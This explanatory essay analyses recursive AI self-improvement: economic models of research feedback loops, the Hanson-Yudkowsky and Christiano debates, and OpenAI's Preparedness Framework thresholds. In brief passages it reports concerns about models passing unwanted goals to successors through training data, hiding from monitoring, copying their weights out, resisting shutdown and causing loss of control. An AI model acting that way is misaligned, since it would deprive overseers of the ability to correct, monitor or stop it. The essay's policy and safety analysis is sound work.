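The equation for *r* leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90 percent of its R&D compute on experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model, and 10 percent on final training runs. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, most may be able to do little except think.

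Whether that would stop the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers could design better tests and discard bad ideas without running them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two can replace each other fairly easily, which corresponds to an "elasticity of substitution" above 1. An elasticity of 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions.

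Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, so research labour could make up for a shortage of compute. In that case, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. For their second estimate, they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is below the lowest value the theory allows but not statistically different from 0. With a value that low, additional researchers add almost nothing unless they can also run more experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

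Both estimates come from the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. The researchers had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the result, but if the ratio changed over the years, it could distort both estimates, especially the second. The data come almost entirely from years in which AI did little of the research.

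The underlying disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Researchers already use "scaling laws", equations fitted to small training runs, to predict how larger ones will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. But some methods are only clearly useful at large scale. The Transformer, for example, brings fairly small gains unless it is trained with a lot of compute.

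However, the low compute needs of small tests don't by themselves remove the bottleneck. In the second calculation, testing at a thousandth of full size multiplies the number of possible experiments once, and then the limit applies again at the higher level. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests, or from none. More efficient training methods don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-size models by the same proportion.

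GovAI calls the evidence on compute mixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle much of the question by randomly varying how much labour and compute each research team gets and comparing the teams' progress. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, a survey asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

A company that is short of chips can also buy more. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate loop. It is slower than the software loop because making chips and building and powering data centres takes time.

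Training also takes time, and large runs can last three months or more. Ord shows that if each trip around the loop always takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Each could bring a larger improvement than the last, but software quality could not reach infinity by a fixed date, as it does in the equation when *r* is above 1, unless the trips kept getting shorter. GovAI mentions some possible shortcuts, such as improving one model repeatedly through post-training instead of starting again, but does not know how much they would help. Progress that falls short of Ord's extreme case could still be much faster than today's.

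### Why no model has to modify itself

In the equation, *S* describes the software a company has and *E* describes the work it gets done. The equation has no term for whether the system doing the work is the same one that improves. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, describes the final stage as each new Claude "built by the version before it", in a passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The older version can build the new one without any change to its own weights, as in the earlier example of the 20 percent saving.

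The models don't have to become more intelligent for the loop to speed up. Suppose a team of agents halves the cost of running the company's current model. The company can then run twice as many copies to look for further savings. If *r* is above 1, the savings arrive faster and faster. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". It is probably a lower bound on what the loop could do, since the agents could also work on making the model more capable.

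A rule against models changing their own weights would therefore not stop this loop, because the company could give every agent read-only access to its own code and still have thousands of agents improving the next model. To slow the loop, the company would have to limit how much research the agents did, how much compute they used, or how quickly their results went into new models.

### When the last human step goes

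Removing the last human task can matter much more than removing the one before it. If AI does 99 percent of the work a thousand times faster and people do the remaining 1 percent at their old speed, the whole process runs about 91 times faster. If AI does the last 1 percent a thousand times faster too, the whole process runs a thousand times faster, provided that experiments and training can keep up. Anthropic expects the pace of progress once AI does all the work to depend on compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

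Even so, full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If *r* is 0.8, progress at a company with no human researchers would still slow as ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good's argument. They also distinguish being able to automate research from choosing to do it. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs after AI could replace them.

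The clearer change is that people would know less about the research process. Anthropic expects them to move from doing research to checking the output of a "virtual lab". Toner and colleagues expect them to have less time to review the work and fewer results written in a form they can understand, because competition pushes companies to move quickly. GovAI adds that people who no longer do the research could lose the skills they need to find its faults.

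A model with an unwanted goal might also write training data or grading rules that give its successor the same goal, perhaps without anyone noticing. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. It also thinks models might discover safety methods that people have not found. The company says this is the part of the future it is least certain about.

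### What the experts agreed on and disputed

People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society attended the day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025 that led to Toner and colleagues' report. They agreed that leading companies already used their best models to build better ones, and most expected this use to grow. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one, but disagreed widely about how likely it was and how it ranked among the other risks of AI.

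The report describes four ways automation could develop. In two of them, the "explosion" and the "fizzle", AI takes over more and more of the work. In the explosion, productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each bottleneck is soon overcome. In the fizzle, the research yields too little to keep improvement going. The two could look very similar from inside a company for some time, since they differ mainly in how much progress the research yields rather than in how much of it AI does.

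In the third version, some tasks are hard to automate and hold back the rest, as in the 100-hour project. In the fourth, an "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people would remain central even if AI took over every task they do today. A company that measured automation against an old list of tasks could report that AI did nearly everything while its researchers were as busy as ever.

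More data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain evidence against its view. At the time, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick fix. A rising share of automated tasks might show that full automation is approaching, or only that AI is finishing the easy tasks first. Participants still wanted much better data from companies, including how they divide spending between staff and compute, how large a task they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

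They also disagreed about what fully automated AI research would mean for everyone else. Some thought that a system able to do it would obviously be good at most other things. Others expected AI to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could transform fields such as medicine or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows for such a delay, because AI can rapidly improve at designing algorithms while its broader abilities lag. A lag would give governments time to respond, but only if they knew what was happening inside the company.

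## The view that progress belongs to the whole industry

An AI company makes very little of what its research depends on. It uses chips that other firms design and manufacture, its engineers rely on free software that outsiders maintain, and its models use the Transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Customers find faults and uses that the company's staff missed. On this view, the whole network of developers, suppliers, universities and users improves together. AI speeds up progress by making all of them more productive, and a company that cut itself off would soon fall behind.

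The view that progress belongs to the whole industry includes two claims, that improvements come from many sources and that they spread between companies. Evidence for the first doesn't show the second, because a company could take most of its ideas from others and still keep its own best ideas secret.

### Hanson's tool company

Robin Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, local jump in one AI system's ability. Under Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the system becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around" in weeks or hours.

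Hanson guessed that machine intelligence might cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly 16 years to between a week and a month, but he doubted that a single project would get most of that growth.

Hanson's argument starts with tools that people use to improve other tools. A better lathe makes better drills, and better drills help make the next lathe. When such a cycle is short and each tool helps the others a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, but most of these bursts soon end. Hanson thinks at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

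Hanson then asks readers to imagine investing in "UberTool", a company that claims to have found an exceptionally good set of such tools. UberTool would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Eventually its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing this, and Hanson asks why anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

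The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made even the team radically more productive. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

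Engelbart's team is weak evidence about AI, however, because its tools didn't design anything. They helped people write, find and share documents, but people still had to come up with the ideas.

Yudkowsky's main reply, as in his argument about reinvested thinking, was that earlier inventions left the designer's brain almost unchanged, while an AI system could use each improvement to improve the designer. Growth from earlier tools would therefore be a poor guide to growth from AI.

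Hanson answered that this theory fits history badly. If changes to the designer matter most, inventions that changed how people think, such as writing and science, should have caused the largest jumps in growth. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking appeared at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry took off when networks of specialists formed, which required a large enough economy. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and suggested that farming had led to cities and cities to writing. Hanson then asked why a future change of this kind should speed up growth if past ones had not.

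Neither side can prove much from history, because there are so few transitions to compare and historians still disagree about their causes. Hanson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history. A system that can change any part of itself may still be unable to identify which changes would help, and that knowledge may have to come from many people trying many things.

Late in the debate, Yudkowsky tried to identify the source of the disagreement. He thought Hanson modeled AI systems as black boxes that resemble human workers but cost less, while he himself wanted to know what would happen if someone made the mind inside the box larger, faster or better designed. He argued that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Hanson replied that he had also considered communities of faster minds, and that any model useful for forecasting has to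 leave out detail.

Events since 2008 have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading AI systems came from large companies with many suppliers, which fits Hanson's view much better than the idea of a small team with a secret. But Hanson also thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Today's models acquired far more of that knowledge through one general training method applied to a very large body of text. As Yudkowsky expected, a few broad ideas replaced much piecemeal work.

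### What lets a leader pull ahead

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any market gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added several more, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The table applies some of these conditions to AI companies.

| Condition | Effect on the leader's advantage | AI companies in 2026 |
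|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller | Staff change jobs, and rivals can study released models |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Frontier models use the same basic network design |
| Shared suppliers | Smaller | Chip companies sell to competing developers |
| Success depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | Most gains are small, but ideas like the Transformer appear every few years |
| Unequal resources | Larger | The largest developers spend far more on compute than a university could |
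| Recursivity | Larger | Each company's best models help to build its next ones |

Hanson observed that the gaps between winners and losers were much smaller in farming and industry than among the earliest forms of life, one of which seems to have eliminated all the others. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. The gaps could widen again if companies became much better at keeping their methods secret.

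### Drexler's services

Hanson's posts were about whole economies. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI research. If advances in AI can eventually speed up any human task, they can eventually speed up all of AI research, since the parts that people still do are human tasks. This doesn't require a system that can do everything, because designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a better network design and designing a chip are separate, loosely linked jobs. By 2017, programs could search for better network designs and training rules, though people had to define the range of options.

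Drexler describes AI systems by the services they provide, meaning the tasks they do for clients, which can be people or other programs. One service might translate documents, and another might develop new translation systems. A large enough collection of development services could produce a system for almost any task on request. Drexler regards that ability as general intelligence, and it belongs to the collection rather than to any one service.

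His example of self-driving cars shows how machines can improve without modifying themselves. If each of a million cars learned only from its own journeys and rewrote its own software, each would have little experience to learn from, and nobody could test a million different versions. A manufacturer can instead gather data from the entire fleet, which may drive millions of miles a day, train one new version, test it and send it to every car.

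Drexler argues that putting all the research skills into one self-improving agent would make the engineering harder, because drawing a boundary around a complicated system doesn't simplify its contents. Advanced AI research might produce such an agent, but wouldn't depend on one.

Drexler was largely right that development and use would be separate. Companies train a model, test it, and usually release it with fixed weights. He was less accurate about specialisation, because he expected services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run on substantially distinct systems. A single general-purpose model now translates, proves theorems and writes code. Combining many skills in one set of weights has been more useful than he allowed for, so a company's "collection of services" may consist largely of copies of one model.

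One company could also own all the services. Drexler writes that R&D automation is "compatible with both strong and weak centralization". His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that one system must improve itself, but not to expect many companies to share the gains.

He hoped this arrangement would make AI easier to control, because people could test each stable product before using it, and basic research could move quickly without any system having broad authority to act. He still expected serious risks. The same services could help criminals or help someone build the kind of agent that the arrangement made unnecessary, and fast research could bring these dangers sooner.

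### Weaker systems come first

A company that suddenly discovered how to build a far better AI system could leave its competitors behind, even in an industry that shared most of its knowledge. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that such a jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that before anyone builds a decisive AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal.

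He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An economy that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than past growth.

Part of the argument is that competition for profit gives investors a reason to fund weaker systems before stronger ones. Suppose a company can raise $1 billion to train a system powerful enough to take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could probably have raised $500 million to train a weaker system that could transform the world but not take it over, and then earned enormous profits for six months. Investors would have had the same reason to fund a still weaker system before that. By the time the strongest system arrived, several developers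 would have strong systems, and AI would have been speeding up research for years.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, he treats making further AI progress without human help as one more task on which researchers could measure AI systems. If performance on this task rises smoothly, AI will at first make progress about as fast as people did just before it took over. For example, if people had been doubling training efficiency every six months, AI working alone would also start by doubling it about every six months. Progress might then accelerate, but it would start from a pace that competitors already knew.

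In 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in a published exchange with Christiano. He accepted that weaker systems come first but denied that this makes their effects gradual. He argued that a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one, just as the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it actually could. He also argued that having most of a technology rarely brings most of the results. For example, nobody used 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas to launch a currency a year earlier that handled a tenth as many transactions.

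Yudkowsky's main example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are built in very similar ways but whose effects on the world are very different. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful at science or engineering. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected them to find useful abilities earlier and improve them more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that a small change in brain design had still opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. He argued that similar changes could exist for AI, and that developers might come across one before their weaker systems had transformed the economy.

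He thought the transformation would be slow in any case, because laws and institutions hold back many uses of technology. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and other steps take up most of the time. He himself expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until a powerful AI system killed everyone.

So far, events have followed the order Christiano predicted. For some time, several companies have used AI agents that can do parts of AI research but not all of it, and customers pay for these agents. But the world economy is growing far more slowly than 19 percent a year. These weaker systems have not yet had the economic effects he expected from their stronger successors, so Yudkowsky's objection about slow adoption still has force.

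The argument is also more about the timing of progress than about how many companies share in it. One company could build every system in the sequence, each a little better than the last. Christiano expects many strong developers only because he also assumes that competitors can raise money, find similar methods and enter the market at each stage.

### Every company at once

In February 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, described all the leading American developers automating their research at the same time. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each company's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand people to tens and then hundreds of thousands of workers, most of them AI agents. Ball doesn't expect one recognisable moment when this happens, and he expects it to take place "almost entirely behind closed doors".

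Ball imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 look for new kinds of AI. He starts from a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a single company's researchers make its use of compute about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise that figure by a fifth, double it or, in an extreme case, multiply it by ten.

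| Outcome | Efficiency gain in one year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4 times | 6 months |
| Gain rises by a fifth | 4.8 times | 5.3 months |
| Gain doubles | 8 times | 4 months |
| Gain is ten times as large | 40 times | 2.3 months |

"Ten times more progress" can mean very different things. In Ball's extreme case, efficiency doubles less than three times as often as before. If ten times the research effort instead made it double ten times as often, a year would bring 20 doublings, a gain of about a million times. Ball considers even his much more modest extreme case unlikely, because human researchers may already have found most of the practical gains.

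Ball is less certain about the 200 people looking for new kinds of AI. Agents could test their ideas much faster, but some ideas need data that AI researchers can't produce on their own, such as recordings of physical work for training robots. Managers would still have to decide which projects get scarce compute, and he thinks the internal politics of those decisions would be harder to automate than coding.

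In this picture, several companies run similar loops side by side. They need not learn from each other, and Ball does not argue that they will. If each loop depended only on its own company's work, the industry would improve quickly, but the right description would still be that AI takes over a company's research. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that accepts self-improvement but rejects a fast takeoff, describes an oligopoly of two or perhaps three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones, so slower growth does not guarantee that more companies will take part.

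Some writers consider the entire economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary work across many industries than by speeding up research. They argue that research accounts for less of economic growth than people often assume. They also think a researcher's job requires so many different skills that an AI system able to do all of it could already do a great many other jobs.

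Broad automation could in turn speed up AI, since a larger economy can pay for more chips, power stations and data. But economic value and faster AI progress are different things. A training method that halves the cost of the next model might barely raise national income and still matter more to AI research than automating a million office jobs.

### How far behind the followers are

One way to test whether gains spread is to measure how long other developers take to match the leader. Open-weight models are useful for this because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can test them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares them with the best closed models available to the public, using benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1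 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a longer gap for cybersecurity.

These figures count against the idea that any company has found a public advantage that others can't match for years. They show less clearly how the followers caught up. A developer can read published research, hire a competitor's staff, train a model on a better model's answers, or find the same method independently, which is not diffusion. A follower that learns mainly from a leader's released models may also be able to stay close behind but not take the lead. Telling these cases apart would require tracing particular methods from one company to another, which can't be done with benchmark scores.

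Benchmarks also cover only some abilities. The longer gap in cybersecurity may mean that followers catch up at different speeds in different fields, although Raschka and Epoch AI made their estimates at different times and used different tests. If a follower trained its model specifically for the kinds of problems in a benchmark, its score would make it look closer to the leader than it was.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer matches it three months after that. The public gap is three months, but the follower got an equally good model seven months after the leader did. The seven-month gap matters more for AI research because the leader's agents could use the better model throughout.

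Companies withhold methods as well as models. Customers can test a released model, but its answers reveal only part of how the company trained it, and nothing about many of the failed experiments. A competitor might match the model and still be worse at making the next one. A company with a weaker model may also develop more efficient methods than the leader because it has to work with fewer chips.

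Even when a lag is measured accurately, its effect depends on the speed of progress. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as that of a developer three months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader's is eight times as efficient. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the decisive improvement takes weeks or hours, so a three-month lead would be more than enough for one project to win. The current gap is good evidence that progress has been widely available while it was fairly slow, but it doesn't show that followers would keep up if it became much faster.

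Automation could also change how knowledge spreads between companies. When people do the research, some eventually take what they know to another company. If agents do most of it, fewer people will understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere. However, anyone who stole the model's weights could run many copies of those agents at once.

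## What OpenAI's "AI Self-improvement" category covers

OpenAI's safety policy has a category called "AI Self-improvement". Most of the category's wording describes how much work OpenAI's researchers get done and how quickly the company's models improve, although the name suggests a system that rewrites itself.

### The current version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the second version of a policy that the company introduced in December 2023. It was the policy's first revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI promised more changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement about a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version, so that version appears to be in force.

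Version 2 tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreparable.

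Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which top leadership can accept or reject.

### Which words describe a system and which a company

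OpenAI defines the category as an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, "including to increase the system's own capability". The word "including" means that a system improving itself is one case among several. A model that found the 20 percent saving from the earlier example would show this ability whether engineers applied the method to that model, its successor or an unrelated one.

| Part of the category | Wording | What it describes |
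|---|---|---|
| Definition | "accelerate AI research" | Research in general, wherever it happens |
| Definition | "the system's own capability" | One system |
| High | "The model's impact" | One model, judged by its effect on other people's work |
| High | "every OpenAI researcher" | The company's research staff |
| Critical | "recursively self improving" | One system |
| Critical | "fully automated AI R&D" | The whole research process |
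| Critical | "superhuman research-scientist agent" | One agent's skill at a job |
| Critical | "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time | The pace at which better models appear |

A model reaches High if its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Since this describes an engineer's job, a model could reach High without being any good at choosing what to study. It also would not have to change its own weights or scaffold.

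Because the comparison is always with 2024, gains add up across models. If three successive models each contributed a third of an assistant, the last would reach High even though it added only a third of an assistant to what researchers already had. It is less clear whether "impact" means a model's effect in actual use or its effect if everyone used it. A very capable model that only ten people at the company had access to could meet the threshold on the second reading but not the first. Nobody can observe how today's researchers would perform with the tools of 2024, so deciding whether a model meets the threshold requires an estimate.

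OpenAI treats High as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants its large investments in safety and security well under way by then. The only safeguard it lists at this level is stronger security. For models that are High in cybersecurity, it also calls for protection against misuse by customers and, when it uses a model widely internally, against misbehaviour by the model itself. The second protection seems at least as relevant to a model that does AI research, since most of its work would happen inside OpenAI. Another part of the framework partly addresses this. If a model can pursue long tasks without direction and is High in any tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended.

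### Two tests for "recursively self improving"

At the Critical level, OpenAI equates a model that is "capable of recursively self improving" with "fully automated AI R&D". But agents could do all of a company's research without any of them altering itself. OpenAI then gives two tests for this level, and meeting either is enough.

One test requires a superhuman research-scientist agent. OpenAI calls this the leading indicator because such an agent should appear before its effects on the pace of progress. The test describes a single agent, but it concerns the agent's skill as a scientist, not whether it changes itself. The wording doesn't specify whether "superhuman" means better than a typical researcher or better than the best one. Even a superhuman agent would not fully automate AI R&D if people still had to build the data sets and keep the chips running.

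A model passes the other test, which is about speed, if it causes an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the calendar time such progress took in 2024, and if this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement of that size in four weeks, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. Because the model must be "causing" the improvement, any speedup that comes from the company buying more chips would not count.

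Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the speed test. If agents do 18 of the 20 weeks of work ten times faster and people do the other two weeks at their old pace, a generation takes 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 weeks. That passes, although people's work fills more than half of the time. A company whose research is fully automated still fails the speed test if training and experiments take six weeks that nobody can shorten, however fast its agents work. The research-agent test might cover this case.

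Passing also doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. A company that became five times as fast and then stayed at that speed would pass, even if *r*, the return on research effort in GovAI's model, were below 1 and progress were about to slow down. Requiring the pace to last several months rules out a single lucky jump, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

The result of the speed test also comes late. A company producing a generation every four weeks would produce about three in three months, or 65 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before anyone could confirm that the speed had lasted. OpenAI therefore labels the test a lagging indicator, and the framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as on those that have.

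OpenAI's stated concern at this level is that new abilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight can find and deal with them. One of these risks is losing control of the AI system itself, which is the main worry on the single-system view. The rest follow from the pace of research, regardless of the models' goals. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards.

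### A threshold for one model inside a larger process

The framework applies to models and agents one at a time. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and important agents that it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. Covering internal agents closes a possible loophole, since a company could otherwise automate its research with a model it never released.

An episode involving cybersecurity gives some idea of what happens to the rest of OpenAI's research when a threshold restricts one model. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might be Critical in that category, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models' use rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the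 total hardly changed.

The restriction served OpenAI's cybersecurity purpose because the dangerous ability was in Astra. If the concern had been the pace of AI research, moving the chips to other models would have undone some of the benefit. A halt that covered only the model over the threshold could leave a company's software feedback loop running on slightly weaker models. The framework's phrase "halt further development" could cover more than that one model, but the framework doesn't specify how much of the company's research would have to stop.

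The framework covers other developers mainly in a clause about rivals that release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements, provided that it acknowledged this publicly, did not meaningfully raise the overall risk and still protected its models better than the rival did. OpenAI has no threshold for the industry as a whole. If models from several companies together made AI research five times faster, perhaps none of OpenAI's own models would have contributed enough to reach a threshold.

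### From "Model Autonomy" to self-improvement

OpenAI's (2023) original framework was closer to the single-system view. OpenAI placed self-improvement within a broader category called "Model autonomy" because it reasoned that a model needs autonomy before it can improve itself, escape with its own weights or acquire resources.

A model reached High in that category if it could do new, open-ended machine learning tasks in a working codebase that were a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trained a new model on highly varied data to make it better at editing code. A model reached Critical if it could earn enough to survive and copy itself in the outside world, get its own weights past the security measures of the time, or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency.

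An evaluator could test all of these on one model. Doubling efficiency is a bigger version of the 20 percent saving, and a model that did this alone could qualify even if the company's overall research did not speed up. But the example for High involved training a new model, so "self-improvement" already included work on a model other than the one being tested.

Version 2 split the category into three. AI Self-improvement became a tracked category. "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.

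OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement from the other two abilities. Self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI abilities that would be hard to track and might have severe and unpredictable effects, and OpenAI measures it with different tests. The company thought it did not yet understand how the other two abilities could cause harm well enough to give them the same scrutiny.

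These grounds for the split are sensible, since a model could speed up research enormously without trying to escape. But the split also moved much of what worries people about a single self-improving system out of the "AI Self-improvement" category. A system that gathers computing power and resists shutdown belongs under Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, while "AI Self-improvement" mostly covers the acceleration of research.

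Version 2 also changed the consequences of reaching High. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored High in any category after safeguards, although it could develop the model further. Version 2 allows deployment if the safeguards are good enough, and it lists security as the requirement for self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European Union law, also links self-improvement to control. It lists self-improvement as one possible cause of "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. To reach the highest of three tiers, a model must outperform the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and be able to hide from monitoring. The tiers don't refer to the speed of OpenAI's research, so a huge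 acceleration would not by itself put a model in the highest tier if people could easily monitor the agents producing it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the company has one document centred on research speed and another centred on a model's behaviour.

### How OpenAI has applied the label

OpenAI first used version 2 for its models o3 and o4-mini and placed both below High in all three categories. By July 2026, its ratings differed between categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models Sol, Terra and Luna, rates all three models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. OpenAI gave the updated versions of Sol and Luna the same ratings in August.

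OpenAI built an internal set of tests from real AI research tasks to measure research ability. The Decoder reports that the tasks include debugging research systems, making training and low-level chip code more efficient, running experiments and improving another model. OpenAI combines the results into an index named after recursive self-improvement (RSI), on which Sol scored 16.2 points higher than the earlier GPT-5.5. The Decoder also reports that Sol post-trained the smaller Luna by itself, from a rather vague prompt.

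Sol's training of Luna is a good example of AI R&D automation, but it didn't improve Sol. Luna also scores lower than Sol on the index, so it is a weaker researcher. For the gains to compound, Sol would have to help produce a model better than itself at AI research.

The index measures how well one model does a set of research tasks, while the High threshold depends on what the model does for a whole research staff. A model could gain 16.2 points on tasks that take up little of researchers' time, which would help the staff little. A smaller gain could help them more if it removed a bottleneck that had delayed everyone.

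### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI also has public goals for research automation that are separate from the framework. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal it set a year earlier of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for agents that can handle well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person several days.

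This came only weeks after OpenAI had rated the August versions of Sol and Luna below High, but the two judgements don't have to conflict. A mid-career engineer can work out more of the details alone than an intern, who needs clear instructions. Agents in OpenAI's research organisation often needed help, although in mid-August they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, which sounds like more than one assistant per researcher. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

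OpenAI's next goal is a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would be close to the superhuman research agent in the Critical threshold, though it need not be superhuman itself. OpenAI is therefore trying to build a system very near the threshold where its own policy would require it to stop and specify stronger safeguards.

### What OpenAI means by RSI

OpenAI's public statements use "RSI" more broadly than its framework does. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company's September 2026 proposal for international standards applied the term to AI that does a growing share of the work on its own successors. RSI in this sense is a matter of degree, and a successor can be a completely different model. The proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also aims to keep people in the "self-improvement loop".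 That would be a contradiction under the framework's wording, where recursive self-improvement means full automation.

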